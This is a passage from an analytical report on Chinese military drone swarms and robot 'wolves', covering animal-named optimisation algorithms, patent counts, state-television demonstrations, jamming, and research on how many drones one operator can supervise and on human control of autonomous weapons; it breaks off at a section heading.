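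The connection with ants, coyotes and whales is looser still. Ant colony optimisation, the coyote optimisation algorithm and the whale optimisation algorithm are all published, general-purpose search methods, and the work very probably used these or variants of them. Inbox.lv calls the resulting improvements in cooperation between unmanned systems "theoretical". The sheep that Chin also listed are harder to classify, because some researchers do model how flocks move and how dogs herd them.

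A search method of this type looks for a good answer to a problem with too many possible answers to check one by one. To look for the shortest route for a delivery van with 40 stops, for example, the software generates 50 random routes and measures each one. It then changes the poorer routes to resemble the better ones, adds some random variation so that it does not settle on a route too early, and repeats this a few hundred times. In the whale version, the formula for moving toward the best answer so far traces a spiral, because humpback whales circle their prey while blowing bubbles. The "whales" are the 50 routes, and the software uses no data about real whales.

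Duan's own field has many examples. In *Coordinated target defense for multi-UAVs based on exponentially averaged momentum pigeon-inspired optimization*, the pigeons are part of a method for calculating the best point to aim for, not the drones themselves. In the paper's simulations, this method worked better than two well-known alternatives, genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation. *UAV task allocation method* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a "bald eagle" algorithm with an "Aquila" algorithm, named after a genus of eagles, to share out tasks among drones. It treats this as a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of places, with mountains and threats added. The combined method did better than five others in what the paper calls a complex battlefield environment. The team includes members of a laboratory for smart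 highways and an employee of the carmaker BYD.

Names can also mislead in the other direction. *Dogfight Search* (2026) presents a search algorithm whose aircraft are candidate answers to a problem, though it sounds like software for a fighter jet. Leaders and wingmen lock on to opponents and evade them, and when a leader evades, its wingman must attack. The wingman rules balance searching widely against working more closely on promising answers. The paper uses the algorithm for engineering problems and for planning paths through mountains.

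The ground-strike patent shows how interchangeable the animal names can be. Its title names an improved "wolf pack" algorithm for ground strikes, but the detailed description begins with a method for searching for moving targets, based on improved "pigeon group" optimisation. Most likely, someone reused text from another application and forgot to change the animal name.

Some researchers do train drones using machine learning. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, a Chinese review, covers work that combines rules taken from animals with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. One approach keeps the animal rule and uses the network to tune its settings, such as how closely the drones should follow their neighbours. Others use the network to generate rules or assign roles to the drones as conditions change. The network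 learns from the drones' own attempts, usually in simulation, rather than from recordings of animals.

Whether the rules are written by hand or learned matters more for human control than the choice of animal. A reviewer can read a hand-written score and object to the six points it gives for closeness to the base. If a network has learned its scores over a million simulated fights, the reviewer can mostly only test its behavior, and the tests will not cover every situation that arises in a war.

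### What 930 patent filings measure

The 930 or more Chinese filings that Chin cited came from defence companies, military institutes and universities with military ties, according to Inbox.lv. By comparison, roughly 60 were published in the United States, including ten filed by Chinese organisations. The ratio is more than 15 to one, or almost 19 to one if those ten are excluded.

The gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in effort, or at least in what each country's engineers choose to publish. But the count is of applications, which examiners may not grant, and many come from the same few laboratories. Duan's group had patented confrontation methods based on hawks, pigeons and wolves before the count begins, and if it kept filing similar applications after 2022, the total would include several from that one team.

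"Swarm intelligence" is also the usual academic name for the family of ant, whale and particle swarm algorithms. Depending on how the newspaper searched, some of the 930 applications may use such an algorithm to place radar antennas or schedule repairs and have nothing to do with drone swarms. The count might also miss an American company's application for a real drone swarm if it calls the swarm "collaborative autonomy."

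Chinese engineers also had reasons to file that American engineers did not, because for years local governments in China subsidised patent filings and universities counted them when promoting staff. China keeps its national defence patents out of the public record, and the United States can order an inventor to keep an application secret, so the most advanced work in both countries may be missing from the figures.

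Even a perfect count of patents would measure only how many methods people wanted to protect. The 2021 hawk patent, whose 50-against-50 battle ran on one computer, would add as much to the count as a patent for a swarm that had flown for a year. Patents also cover technical methods, so rules on which officer must approve an attack would appear in the PLA's orders and regulations instead.

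## Public demonstrations of Chinese swarms and the role of the operator

The Beihang hawks were simulated, but the PLA and Chinese arms companies have also shown real drones in public, mostly on the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV). CETC flew 67 fixed-wing drones together at the Zhuhai airshow in 2016 and had tested 119 by the following June, according to Mönch's *Swarm Intelligence Key to Future Development*. The swarms shown on television in 2026 were not vastly larger, but their makers now described drones that share out tasks, find a target and strike it, which raises the question of what was left for the operator to do.

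### One soldier and 200 drones

On 20 January 2026, CCTV broadcast details of a drone swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), an Indian article that relies on South China Morning Post reporting, reports that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched simultaneously from several vehicles. The footage showed researchers monitoring the status of many drones on a screen. Each drone could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack.

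Rediff quotes CCTV as describing what one person *can* do. DroneXL (2026) reported the same statement as an event, writing that a single soldier "controlled 200+ fixed-wing drones". That may have happened, but the wording Rediff quotes doesn't establish whether one person has ever controlled 200 drones in flight at once.

Neither Rediff nor Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), who analysed the broadcast for the Asia Society, mentions a target that the drones attacked, so neither account includes an engagement decision to examine. Morris and colleagues highlight control by one soldier, rapid mass launch, automatic task sharing and role switching, but none of these features establishes who approves an attack. A drone that switches to the attack role still needs a target, and neither account makes clear who or what would supply one. The broadcast also includes no measurement of how well one person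 can supervise 200 drones, which would require experiments with operators.

### Atlas and its three targets

On 25 March, CCTV showed what it called the first full-process demonstration of Atlas, CETC's swarm system. Its launch truck, Swarm-2, carries 48 fixed-wing drones and travels with a command vehicle and a support vehicle. EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) reports that one command vehicle can control up to 96 drones, the load of two trucks.

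In the Atlas demonstration, the swarm had to hit whichever of three similar-looking targets on a test range represented a command vehicle, according to a Chinese transcript on the news site Huanqiu. A person had therefore chosen the type of target before launch, and software had to work out which of the three objects it was. If the demonstration was genuine, Atlas did some of the classifying itself, whereas the Beihang hawks only divided up opponents that someone had already classified as enemies.

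The fullest record of the human role is CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), an English script and shot list for the footage. One shot shows an operator at work. Then, over shots of screens, the engineer Zhang Wei says that the swarm "has autonomously identified the command vehicle" and adds, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." A drone approaches and hits the target.

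"We will" suggests that people started the attack, perhaps by pressing a button. In that case, "autonomous" may only mean that the drone guided itself onto a target that a person had confirmed. Some drones in Ukraine already work this way. A pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software flies the drone the last few hundred metres. But Zhang may equally have been narrating what the software was about to do anyway. The shot list includes a screen with the "designated target" but no indication of who designated it, and no listed shot shows an operator approving or refusing the attack.

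The order of events is also uncertain. In CCTV+'s script, the system identifies the command vehicle and then opens the launcher, while EurAsian Times says the launch came before the identification. If the identification came first, an officer could have studied the reconnaissance pictures for as long as necessary before any attack drone left the truck. If the launch came first, armed drones were already in the air when the software identified a target, and the officer would have had less time to check it.

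A single hit is also weak evidence that the recognition is reliable. Software choosing at random among the three objects would hit the right one a third of the time. Five correct hits in a row would be much more convincing, since the odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 243. As in the Beihang simulation, everything that CCTV described in the strike zone was a target, so the test could not show whether the software would have avoided hitting a bus or an ambulance.

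The OECD incident monitor's *China Demonstrates Autonomous AI Drone Swarm for Military Operations* (2026) again claims more than the footage shows. Its AI-written summary says the drones autonomously carried out reconnaissance, jamming and attack missions. CCTV+'s shot list contains one strike and no jamming, and the CCTV+ script mentions electronic warfare drones only as an option a commander could launch first.

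In Global Times comments quoted by EurAsian Times, Chinese military affairs expert Wang Yunfei suggested uses for Atlas that would give an operator very different amounts of time to make decisions. An operator would have minutes to study images from a drone circling a target, but might have to approve dozens of targets almost at once in a mass attack on air defences, with waves of drones arriving from several directions. Wang also mentioned strikes hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away, where keeping any radio link to an operator is difficult. Human supervision of the same Atlas hardware could therefore range from close to almost nonexistent, depending on the mission.

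### The robot wolves

The wolves in Chin's article are four-legged robots that appeared in the military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. CGTN's *Information warfare, unmanned combat groups inspected in V-Day parade* (2025) lists unmanned combat groups among the formations. The robots weigh about 70 kilograms and are used for armed assault, reconnaissance, transport and support, according to To Vima, a Greek newspaper that cites CCTV. Asia Business Daily's *"What Is That?"... China's Parade Surprises with Debut of 'Wolf Robot'* reports that they can carry up to 20 kilograms and run for two and a half hours.

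The parade display is good evidence that the PLA has these machines, or at least that it wants people to think so. Because a parade involves no attacks, the display provides no evidence about who would fire their weapons.

Footage from exercises is a little more informative. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes robot wolves with rifles patrolling mock towns beside infantry while drones watch from above. EMSNow's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations* reports that the CCTV series that featured Atlas also showed a pack of wolves under one soldier, who can direct it by voice or with a special glove. These commands may control only where the pack moves, not when it shoots.

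Singleton and colleagues write that current policy "appears" to keep the robot wolves in "man-in-the-loop" configurations, and that Wang Rui, a PLA marine brigade commander, has publicly stressed that deadly force still requires human approval. This would be the clearest statement of a human role for any of the machines in these demonstrations. However, the footnotes for both claims cite a May 2024 article titled "Chinese Soldiers Train to Fend Off FPV Drones". (FPV, or first-person-view, drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live camera.) The wolves were first shown publicly six months later, at the November 2024 airshow. The article may quote Wang on human approval in general, but it is weak evidence of how the PLA uses these robots.

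The memo also cites Chinese reports that when the wolves are within about 150 metres of an enemy position, they can detect and track targets and be ready to engage them. An onboard Huawei processor supposedly supports "machine-assisted engagement decisions". Both phrases are consistent with a soldier giving the final approval, but neither confirms this.

China North Industries Group, another state-owned arms maker, is offering foreign buyers a strike model called Yuxue along with reconnaissance and logistics models, according to Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026). China's rules would not cover robotic wolves sold abroad, because a foreign army that bought the strike model would set its own rules for firing.

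The operator's role is easier to see in a demonstration that the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) reported on 4 December than in any of the swarm footage. A humanoid robot copies an operator's movements as it crawls with an explosive charge alongside three wolves. If the operator's arm stops, the robot's presumably does too.

### When jamming cuts the radio link

A swarm depends on two sets of radio links, one between the operator and the drones and one among the drones. Jamming will often cut the operator off first, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. With equal transmitters and antennas, a signal from a drone 200 metres away is 10,000 times stronger than one from an operator 20 kilometres away. A ground station can narrow the gap with a bigger antenna and more power. Still, a jammer could quite easily block the operator's signals while leaving the links among the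 drones working.

What happens next depends on an instruction engineers or commanders gave before launch. On the valley road with its missile launchers and water tankers, the four main options would work as follows.

| Instruction for a lost link | What the drone does | Who decides on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to the launch truck | Nobody, since there is no attack |
| Wait | Circles until the link returns or the battery runs low | A person, if the link returns |
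| Continue to a preset target | Attacks the launcher that the operator approved earlier | A person, who can no longer cancel |
| Choose a new target | Searches for a vehicle that looks like a launcher and attacks it | Software |

If a drone returns or waits, a person keeps the decision, but a jammer can stop the attack. Continuing to a preset target resembles firing a cruise missile, because a person has made the decision and cannot take it back. The quality of that decision depends on the information behind it. Ten-minute-old information is probably fine for a radar station with known coordinates, but if a school bus parks next to the radar in those ten minutes, nobody can call off the attack.

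When the target is a vehicle, the difference between continuing an approved attack and choosing a new target starts to blur. Suppose the operator approved a launcher that then drove off, and a water tanker stopped in its place. The drone has to find the launcher again, using the same recognition software it would use to choose a new target. Similarly, the order to hit the command vehicle in the Atlas demonstration seems to preset the target, but software determined which object was the command vehicle. An engineer could therefore truthfully promise that a jammed swarm attacks only preset targets, even though software identifies every one of them.

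Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at NUDT, told CCTV that the team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm amid electromagnetic interference. According to Rediff, drones with this algorithm could still plan their own flight paths and search an area together, but Rediff quotes nothing from Xiang about attacks. Tom's Hardware described the drones as able to cooperate even after losing communication with their operator. This goes further than Xiang's remark, because interference can weaken a link without cutting it. Even if Tom's Hardware is right, the public still doesn't know which of the four instructions NUDT's drones would follow after finding a target.

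### Drones with "zero signal"

*China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports that CETC's engineers make a much bolder claim about Atlas in a state television video. They say the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and operate entirely on their own, without human controls. Hosford thinks that claims about autonomy from China's civilian sector lend this some credibility.

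In Huanqiu's Chinese transcript, however, Zhang Wei is describing where the technology should go. He says the goal (*mubiao*) is for drones to understand their companions' intentions, so that they can finish a task together even with no signal. He then speaks of *developing* navigation that needs no satellites. The last item is large groups of different machines, in the air, on land and on water, that act without people operating them and, in his colloquial phrase, have the final say themselves. Hosford may have worked from English subtitles that left out the word "goal", an omission that would make Zhang appear to be describing an existing capability.

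The ambition to have drones cooperate without radio is credible enough to take seriously, and it would affect human control. Each drone would have to observe its neighbours and predict their movements. If the drone on its left turned toward the first truck, for example, it might attack the second. This could work at close range in clear weather but would fail in smoke or darkness unless the drones had suitable sensors. A swarm that needed no radio signal could also keep operating when nobody could reach it, even to order it to stop. The phrase "without people operating them" might still allow a person to choose the targets before launch, since operating a drone is different from deciding what it attacks. "Have the final say themselves" is harder to reconcile with a person making that decision.

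Today's swarms seem to be a long way from this. A Hoover Institution note supports the warning about radio links in Chin's article, and Chinese researchers also describe swarms' dependence on those links. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (2025), a review in a Chinese aeronautics journal, explains that swarms work by networking and sharing data, and that interference makes them less robust and limits their use where reliability matters most. The review also counts faulty sensor readings and changes in weather or terrain as interference, which even a perfect radio would not prevent.

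Northwestern Polytechnical University has simulated a jamming-proof swarm. DroneXL calls the radio link "the one weakness still holding drone swarms back" and expects much of the existing defence against drones to look dated if such software matures. The PLA therefore has good reason to want it, but there is reason to doubt that Atlas already had it in March, because a rival Chinese team was still presenting the idea as a simulation two months later.

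### CETC's assessment of its own field

CETC's research institute gave a more sober assessment of Chinese swarms in September 2026. Liang reported it under five headings, each with something the institute considers an achievement and something it considers unfinished.

| Capability | What CETC considers achieved | What CETC considers unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses and interference | Resilience of mixed air, land and sea groups under heavy disruption |
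| Situational awareness | Several drones combine their data to screen targets and see through camouflage | Small targets in cluttered scenes |
| Planning and decision-making | Formation changes, path planning, sharing out tasks | New tactics and adaptation against an opponent |
| Mission execution | The whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordination with other machines and other military services |
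| Learning | Improvement through trial and error and simulated opponents | Fully autonomous learning during operations |

Duan's hawk-and-dove research uses game theory, which is meant to compute a good strategy against an opponent who is also adapting. In the row on planning, CETC lists "adaptive game optimization" among the things engineers are still exploring. In CETC's view, then, Chinese swarms can fly in formation and divide up work but cannot yet reliably find a good strategy against an enemy that adapts.

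The row on awareness is more worrying for the engagement decision. CETC counts "autonomous target screening" as mature but admits in the same sentence that small targets in cluttered scenes cause trouble. A city street with people walking between parked cars is far more cluttered than a test range with three vehicles on open ground. If a PLA unit relied on autonomous screening there, the software could mistake a civilian vehicle for a target, and a person checking the picture might be the only safeguard.

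CETC is also less confident about jamming than the table suggests. It writes that swarms can recover by themselves from communication disruptions and electromagnetic interference, but it lists jamming resistance among the areas that need research breakthroughs. Both could be true if the swarms can handle mild interference but not jamming by a determined enemy. That list is hard to reconcile with a swarm that already finishes its missions with no signal.

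None of the five headings in CETC's published criteria for a good swarm, as Liang reports them, covers an operator's ability to understand what the swarm is doing or to stop it. The headings measure combat value, so the omission doesn't show that CETC's swarms lack such controls. The unfinished work on learning could matter later, because a swarm that changed its own behaviour during a mission might no longer behave as it did in testing. That possibility is relevant to China's own diplomatic definition of an unacceptable weapon.

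CETC also criticised its industry for overlapping projects, redundant development and "excessive focus on hype over tangible results", and asked for unified standards and more realistic drills. The company had shown its own swarm on national television less than six months earlier. A manufacturer has little to gain from admitting weaknesses, so CETC's list of unfinished work is probably more reliable than its list of achievements, although the company may also have been seeking more research funding.

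### What staged footage can prove

The Atlas clip that CCTV+ distributes lasts one minute and 19 seconds. At one launch every three seconds, a full Swarm-2 truck needs two minutes and 21 seconds to release its 48 drones. This version of the "full-process demonstration" is therefore edited, and the cuts could have left out any approval by an officer.

Footage like this can show that a launcher works, that drones fly in formation and that at least one of them hit a target, but not how many attempts failed before the televised one, whether anyone was jamming the radios, or what the operator's screen displayed when the drone dived. CETC was advertising autonomy, so the editors had little reason to include a person pressing "approve", and the absence of that shot is weak evidence that the step doesn't exist. A shot of an operator at a console doesn't show that the operator approved the strike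 either.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) reviewed how researchers evaluate unmanned swarms and found unclear measures, vague standards and outdated methods. So when a Chinese company declares a swarm technology mature, there may be no agreed test that the technology has passed.

The next big display is due at the Zhuhai airshow from 7 to 13 December 2026. Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, reports that a company under the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation will show a new version of Hongshan, software that links different unmanned machines and uses AI to generate strike plans. A command centre at the airport is to send orders to a base in Inner Mongolia, 2,600 kilometres away. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the Global Times that the remote end needs autonomous decision-making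 to make up for satellite delays.

How much autonomy those delays justify depends on the task. If the signal goes through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, a picture takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach Zhuhai, and the order takes as long to get back. That half-second is too long for steering a drone around a power line, so the drone should fly itself, but it would hardly matter to an officer who needs twenty seconds to decide whether a truck is a missile launcher.

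## Research on how many drones one person can control

Whether one soldier can control 200 drones, as Chinese state television claimed in January, depends on what the soldier has to do for each drone. For example, an officer who needs twenty seconds to judge one truck needs more than an hour to judge 200. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can manage at once "fan-out".

### The fan-out formula

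Olsen and Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed the measure in 2003 in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand the robot's situation and restore its performance.

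Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Suppose, for illustration, that a drone can search alone for 300 seconds and each interaction takes 10 seconds. Each drone then needs 10 of every 310 seconds, about 3% of the operator's attention, so one person can manage 31 drones. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "plus one" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to attend to 30 others, for a total of 31.

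To reach 200 drones, engineers could let each drone work alone for 1,990 seconds (about 33 minutes) or cut each interaction to 1.5 seconds. The first option is reasonable for a drone that only flies and searches, but the formula does not distinguish between flying alone and firing alone.

Fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, depends on how one measures performance. Olsen and Goodrich suggest that in an assault one might count targets destroyed and losses taken. By that measure, a drone that waits for approval performs worse than one that attacks as soon as its software finds a target, so removing the approval step raises fan-out. A high fan-out can therefore mean that the operator has given up the decision to attack.

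### Why real operators manage fewer

Crandall and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. Drones in a swarm depend on one another, which can make the operator's job harder or easier. If the operator has to coordinate them, the work grows faster than the number of robots, according to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*. If the drones coordinate among themselves, one order can direct many of them, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that this cuts the interaction time per robot. Ten seconds spent on an order to 20 drones is half a second per drone, which raises the calculated fan-out in the example from 31 to 601, but this does not mean that the operator understands what 601 drones are doing.

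Early tests produced much smaller numbers. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first measured how long simulated robots could run unattended, but found that people left them alone for less time than that. Users redirected robots before the robots got stuck, and gave them short errands because they did not trust them with long ones. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), adding robots beyond about eight helped little in these studies.

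Robots also lose time waiting for a person. The operator may be busy with other robots, need a moment to remember what this one was doing, or not have noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including such waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The cut was still 36% in a highly automated system where operators only had to step in for exceptions. If the same percentages applied to the 31 drones in the example, the number would fall to about 10 with the 67% cut and 20 with the 36% cut.

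*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the overestimate by separating how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. If the drones can work alone for 300 seconds but a nervous operator checks each one after 100, fan-out drops from 31 to 11. An overconfident operator who returns after 600 seconds finds drones that stopped working properly five minutes earlier. That delay would mean some lost coverage if the drones carry cameras, but it could kill people if they carry weapons.

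### Approving 200 strikes

Fan-out is calculated on the assumption that robots need attention at different times, but in a mass attack many of them may need it at once. If 200 drones each found a target and the operator took an assumed 10 seconds to approve or refuse each strike, the decisions would take a little over 33 minutes. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could drive 22 kilometres in that time.

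An army that wanted all 200 answers within a minute could give one operator 0.3 seconds per strike, which is far too short, or employ 34 operators. Employing 34 is feasible but gives up much of the saving in personnel that makes swarms attractive. The army would need fewer operators if one person approved something larger than a single target.

| What the person approves | Number of decisions | Time needed (assumed) | What the software settles |
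|---|---|---|---|
| Each target | 200 | 33 minutes, at 10 seconds each | Which drone attacks which approved target |
| A group of 20 drones against one known site | 10 | 10 minutes, at 60 seconds each | Which drone hits which part of the site |
| An area | 1 | 10 minutes | Which objects in the area to attack |
| A target type | 1 | 10 minutes | Where such targets are and which objects count |

Approving targets in groups can improve the officer's decisions. If a group consists of ten radar stations at known positions, the officer has a minute for each decision instead of ten seconds, and still knows what every drone will attack. This advantage is lost if the group is twenty different trucks on one screen, because a minute then leaves three seconds per truck.

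When the officer approves an area or a target type, software chooses the individual targets. The officer can spend the whole ten minutes studying maps and intelligence but never sees the particular truck that a drone will hit. If the software correctly identifies 95% of the objects it attacks, about ten of every 200 attacks will be on the wrong object, and no person will have looked at any of those ten.

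In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found in three experiments that commands to whole groups, though necessary at large scale, reduce the operator's ability to see what an individual robot is doing and to redirect it. An operator needs that ability to stop a single drone from attacking a water tanker.

### Experiments with operators

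The best evidence that one person can run a large swarm comes from an American trial in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up missions in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Two trained commanders, mostly taking turns, directed more than 100 air and ground vehicles, some of them simulated, through a virtual reality headset. They selected "plays" for the vehicles instead of steering them. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander makes minor adjustments to the play, like a quarterback in American football.

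Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used the data to estimate their workload. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates classified them as overloaded. But both commanders had belonged to the project team for four years, so new operators might find the job much harder. The eye tracker also did not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used average values from a model for visual workload, which is probably the most important part of the workload for someone who has to inspect pictures of possible targets.

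The larger problem is that DARPA represented enemies, civilians and bombs with printed tags, similar to QR codes. Each vehicle read a tag and looked up its response in a table, so no person or machine had to work out whether someone was holding a rifle or a broom. The trial is strong evidence that one person can direct 100 vehicles, but it did not test whether that person can make 100 sound engagement decisions. The small aircraft in the trial also had batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so in a 33-minute approval queue many would have had to land before the operator reached their requests.

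In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler skill, noticing a change in the swarm. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers reported its colour and rated their mental effort from 1 to 7. Changing the swarm by two or four drones between clips had little effect on accuracy. Adding eight or more made people less accurate than viewers who had already been watching a swarm of that size, and some participants described stress or panic.

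Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that a real control station could flag a missing drone automatically, so the accuracy results are weak evidence of whether an operator would notice lost drones. The effect of sudden increases in the number of drones is more relevant. An attack in waves, with 48 drones leaving each truck, would produce much larger increases than any in the experiment, when the operator most needs to concentrate.

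Noticing is also only the first level of situational awareness, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. On the valley road, an operator might perceive a long truck, understand that it is a water tanker and anticipate that it will stop in a village where people gather around it. An operator who reaches only the first level can press "approve" but has no independent reason to do so. Larger fleets can weaken situational awareness because the operator has to switch between individual drones and the mission as a whole.

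### Trust in the software's advice

An operator without time to form an opinion may accept the software's label. Psychologists call such over-reliance automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar to the cadets in age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a second opinion, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

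In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. If software mislabelled ten of 200 targets, then at these rates a cadet would switch to the wrong answer in about one of the ten cases and a member of the public in about two.

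Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is hard to interpret because they counted everyone who kept their answer as rejecting the advice, apparently including people who had been right from the start. Too little trust is still dangerous. They cite the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

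The cadets' results are encouraging, and their training may well explain part of the difference. But good judgment was easier in the experiment than it would be in a swarm attack. Participants examined each aircraft before they heard the AI's opinion, while a swarm operator would normally see a truck that the software has already labelled "launcher". They also judged one aircraft at a time, with no others waiting.

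Better software may not make people better at checking it. When Kahn and colleagues told cadets that an adviser had undergone extensive testing, the cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds, compared with 4.6% when the adviser was still in testing. That is sensible if the testing was good, but it also means that an officer who hears that target screening is "mature", as CETC's institute describes it, will probably question it less. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people over-trusted consistently accurate systems more often than systems whose accuracy varied.

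The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, but four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the findings of bias came from online workers who had no stake in the answer and were paid to finish quickly. A trained officer who knows what a missile launcher looks like should therefore do better than these workers, provided the officer has time to look. No PLA officers took part in any of the experiments described here, so how well they would do is unknown.

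### Control through limits set in advance

If one person cannot properly judge 200 targets in the time available, human control over a large swarm has to come mostly from decisions made before the attack. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* draws on a philosophical account of human control that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. That account allows for control through earlier decisions, because neither of its two conditions, tracking and tracing, requires a person to approve every act.

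A swarm meets the tracking condition only if it responds to human reasons. Suppose a commander wants it to spare ambulances. The drones track that reason if they leave an ambulance alone because their software is programmed to recognise and avoid ambulances. If they spare one only because a cloud hid it, the outcome is the same, but they do not meet the condition because they would have attacked it on a clear day.

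Tracing requires that an attack lead back to someone who understood what would happen. An officer's signature on the order does not meet this requirement if the officer wrongly believed that the software could recognise ambulances.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, who becomes a "moral crumple zone", like the part of a car that absorbs the impact. A soldier who approves 200 strikes at ten seconds each is an obvious candidate for this blame. The records would show the 200 human approvals but not who chose the number of drones and the pace of the attack.

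On this account, a commander can control a swarm by limiting its mission, its area, the time during which it may attack and the types of target. Each limit turns a human reason into a rule that software can follow. For example, a boundary that keeps drones off the east bank of a river protects a village there if the map is accurate. If the villagers flee across the river, the drones will still stay within the boundary, but it will no longer protect the villagers, which was the reason for setting it.

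To illustrate the effect of a time limit, suppose that one civilian truck uses the valley road every ten minutes and that the software mistakes one in 20 for a launcher. A swarm with permission to attack for 20 minutes meets two such trucks on average and wrongly attacks 0.1 of them, or one truck in every ten missions. With permission for four hours, it meets 24 and wrongly attacks 1.2 per mission. By choosing 20 minutes instead of four hours, the commander reduces the expected harm by a factor of twelve with the same software.

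A limit on target type helps more when the type is distinctive. Lundgren and Wood point out that some weapons in use for decades already count as autonomous under common definitions, including anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Few civilian objects give off a signal like that of an air-defence radar, but many look like a launcher on a long truck. "Attack only launchers" is therefore a much weaker limit than "attack only this kind of radar", even though both name a single type of military target.

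A swarm under such limits is still an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition if it selects and attacks targets without further action by the operator. The limits control the swarm only if it behaves in combat as it did in testing. Lundgren and Wood think that weapons able to learn and change their own programs during use almost certainly could not go through the testing that lawful use requires.

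### Replacing "control" with "command"

*Meaningful Human Command* builds on a military tradition called mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates the purpose of an operation, its limits and the result it should achieve, and leaves the method to them. The paper proposes the same relationship with machines, which would act on their own within the commander's intent. It gives two practical reasons: direct control needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person loses the speed that armies want AI for.

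The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it for a somewhat different scheme. Devitt's "advance control directives" would specify bounded actions that a weapon may take in a range of situations. They are modeled on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves.

The comparison with medicine also shows the main objection to approval in advance, which is that the commander cannot foresee who will be present at the moment of attack. A commander may approve strikes on launchers along the valley road at two o'clock, when drone pictures show it empty. At half past three, a family whose car has broken down may be standing beside a launcher that the software has correctly identified. The strike would still match the approved target type and area, but the commander approved it expecting no harm to civilians.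 Patients who write care directives cannot foresee everything either, but they take that risk with their own lives, and a doctor at the bedside can still notice that circumstances have changed.

A human subordinate under mission command has a similar role to the doctor. A lieutenant who reaches the road and sees the family can hold fire, because the lieutenant understands why the captain gave the order. *Meaningful Human Command* includes a table, based on earlier work, of how well the principles of mission command apply to machines. Mutual trust gets a "No", while shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative all get "Yes and No". Commanders rely on these principles to delegate decisions, so the paper's own table gives good reason to doubt that "command" can yet replace "control" where civilians may be present. The expert group in Geneva has also dropped "meaningful human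 control", but its newer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", keeps the word "control".

A swarm may search for hours and attack somewhere nobody has looked at since launch, while an artillery shell lands within a minute or two at a place a person chose. Defenders of advance approval can fairly reply that no commander has perfect foresight, since an artillery crew also cannot see who walks into the target area while a shell is in the air. Because the difference is one of time and place, the objection has little force against a ten-minute approval to attack warships in an empty stretch of sea. It is very strong against a two-hour approval to attack military trucks in a city, where people move constantly and the commander's information about them is out of date almost at once.

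## What Chinese military tenders and writings say about the human role

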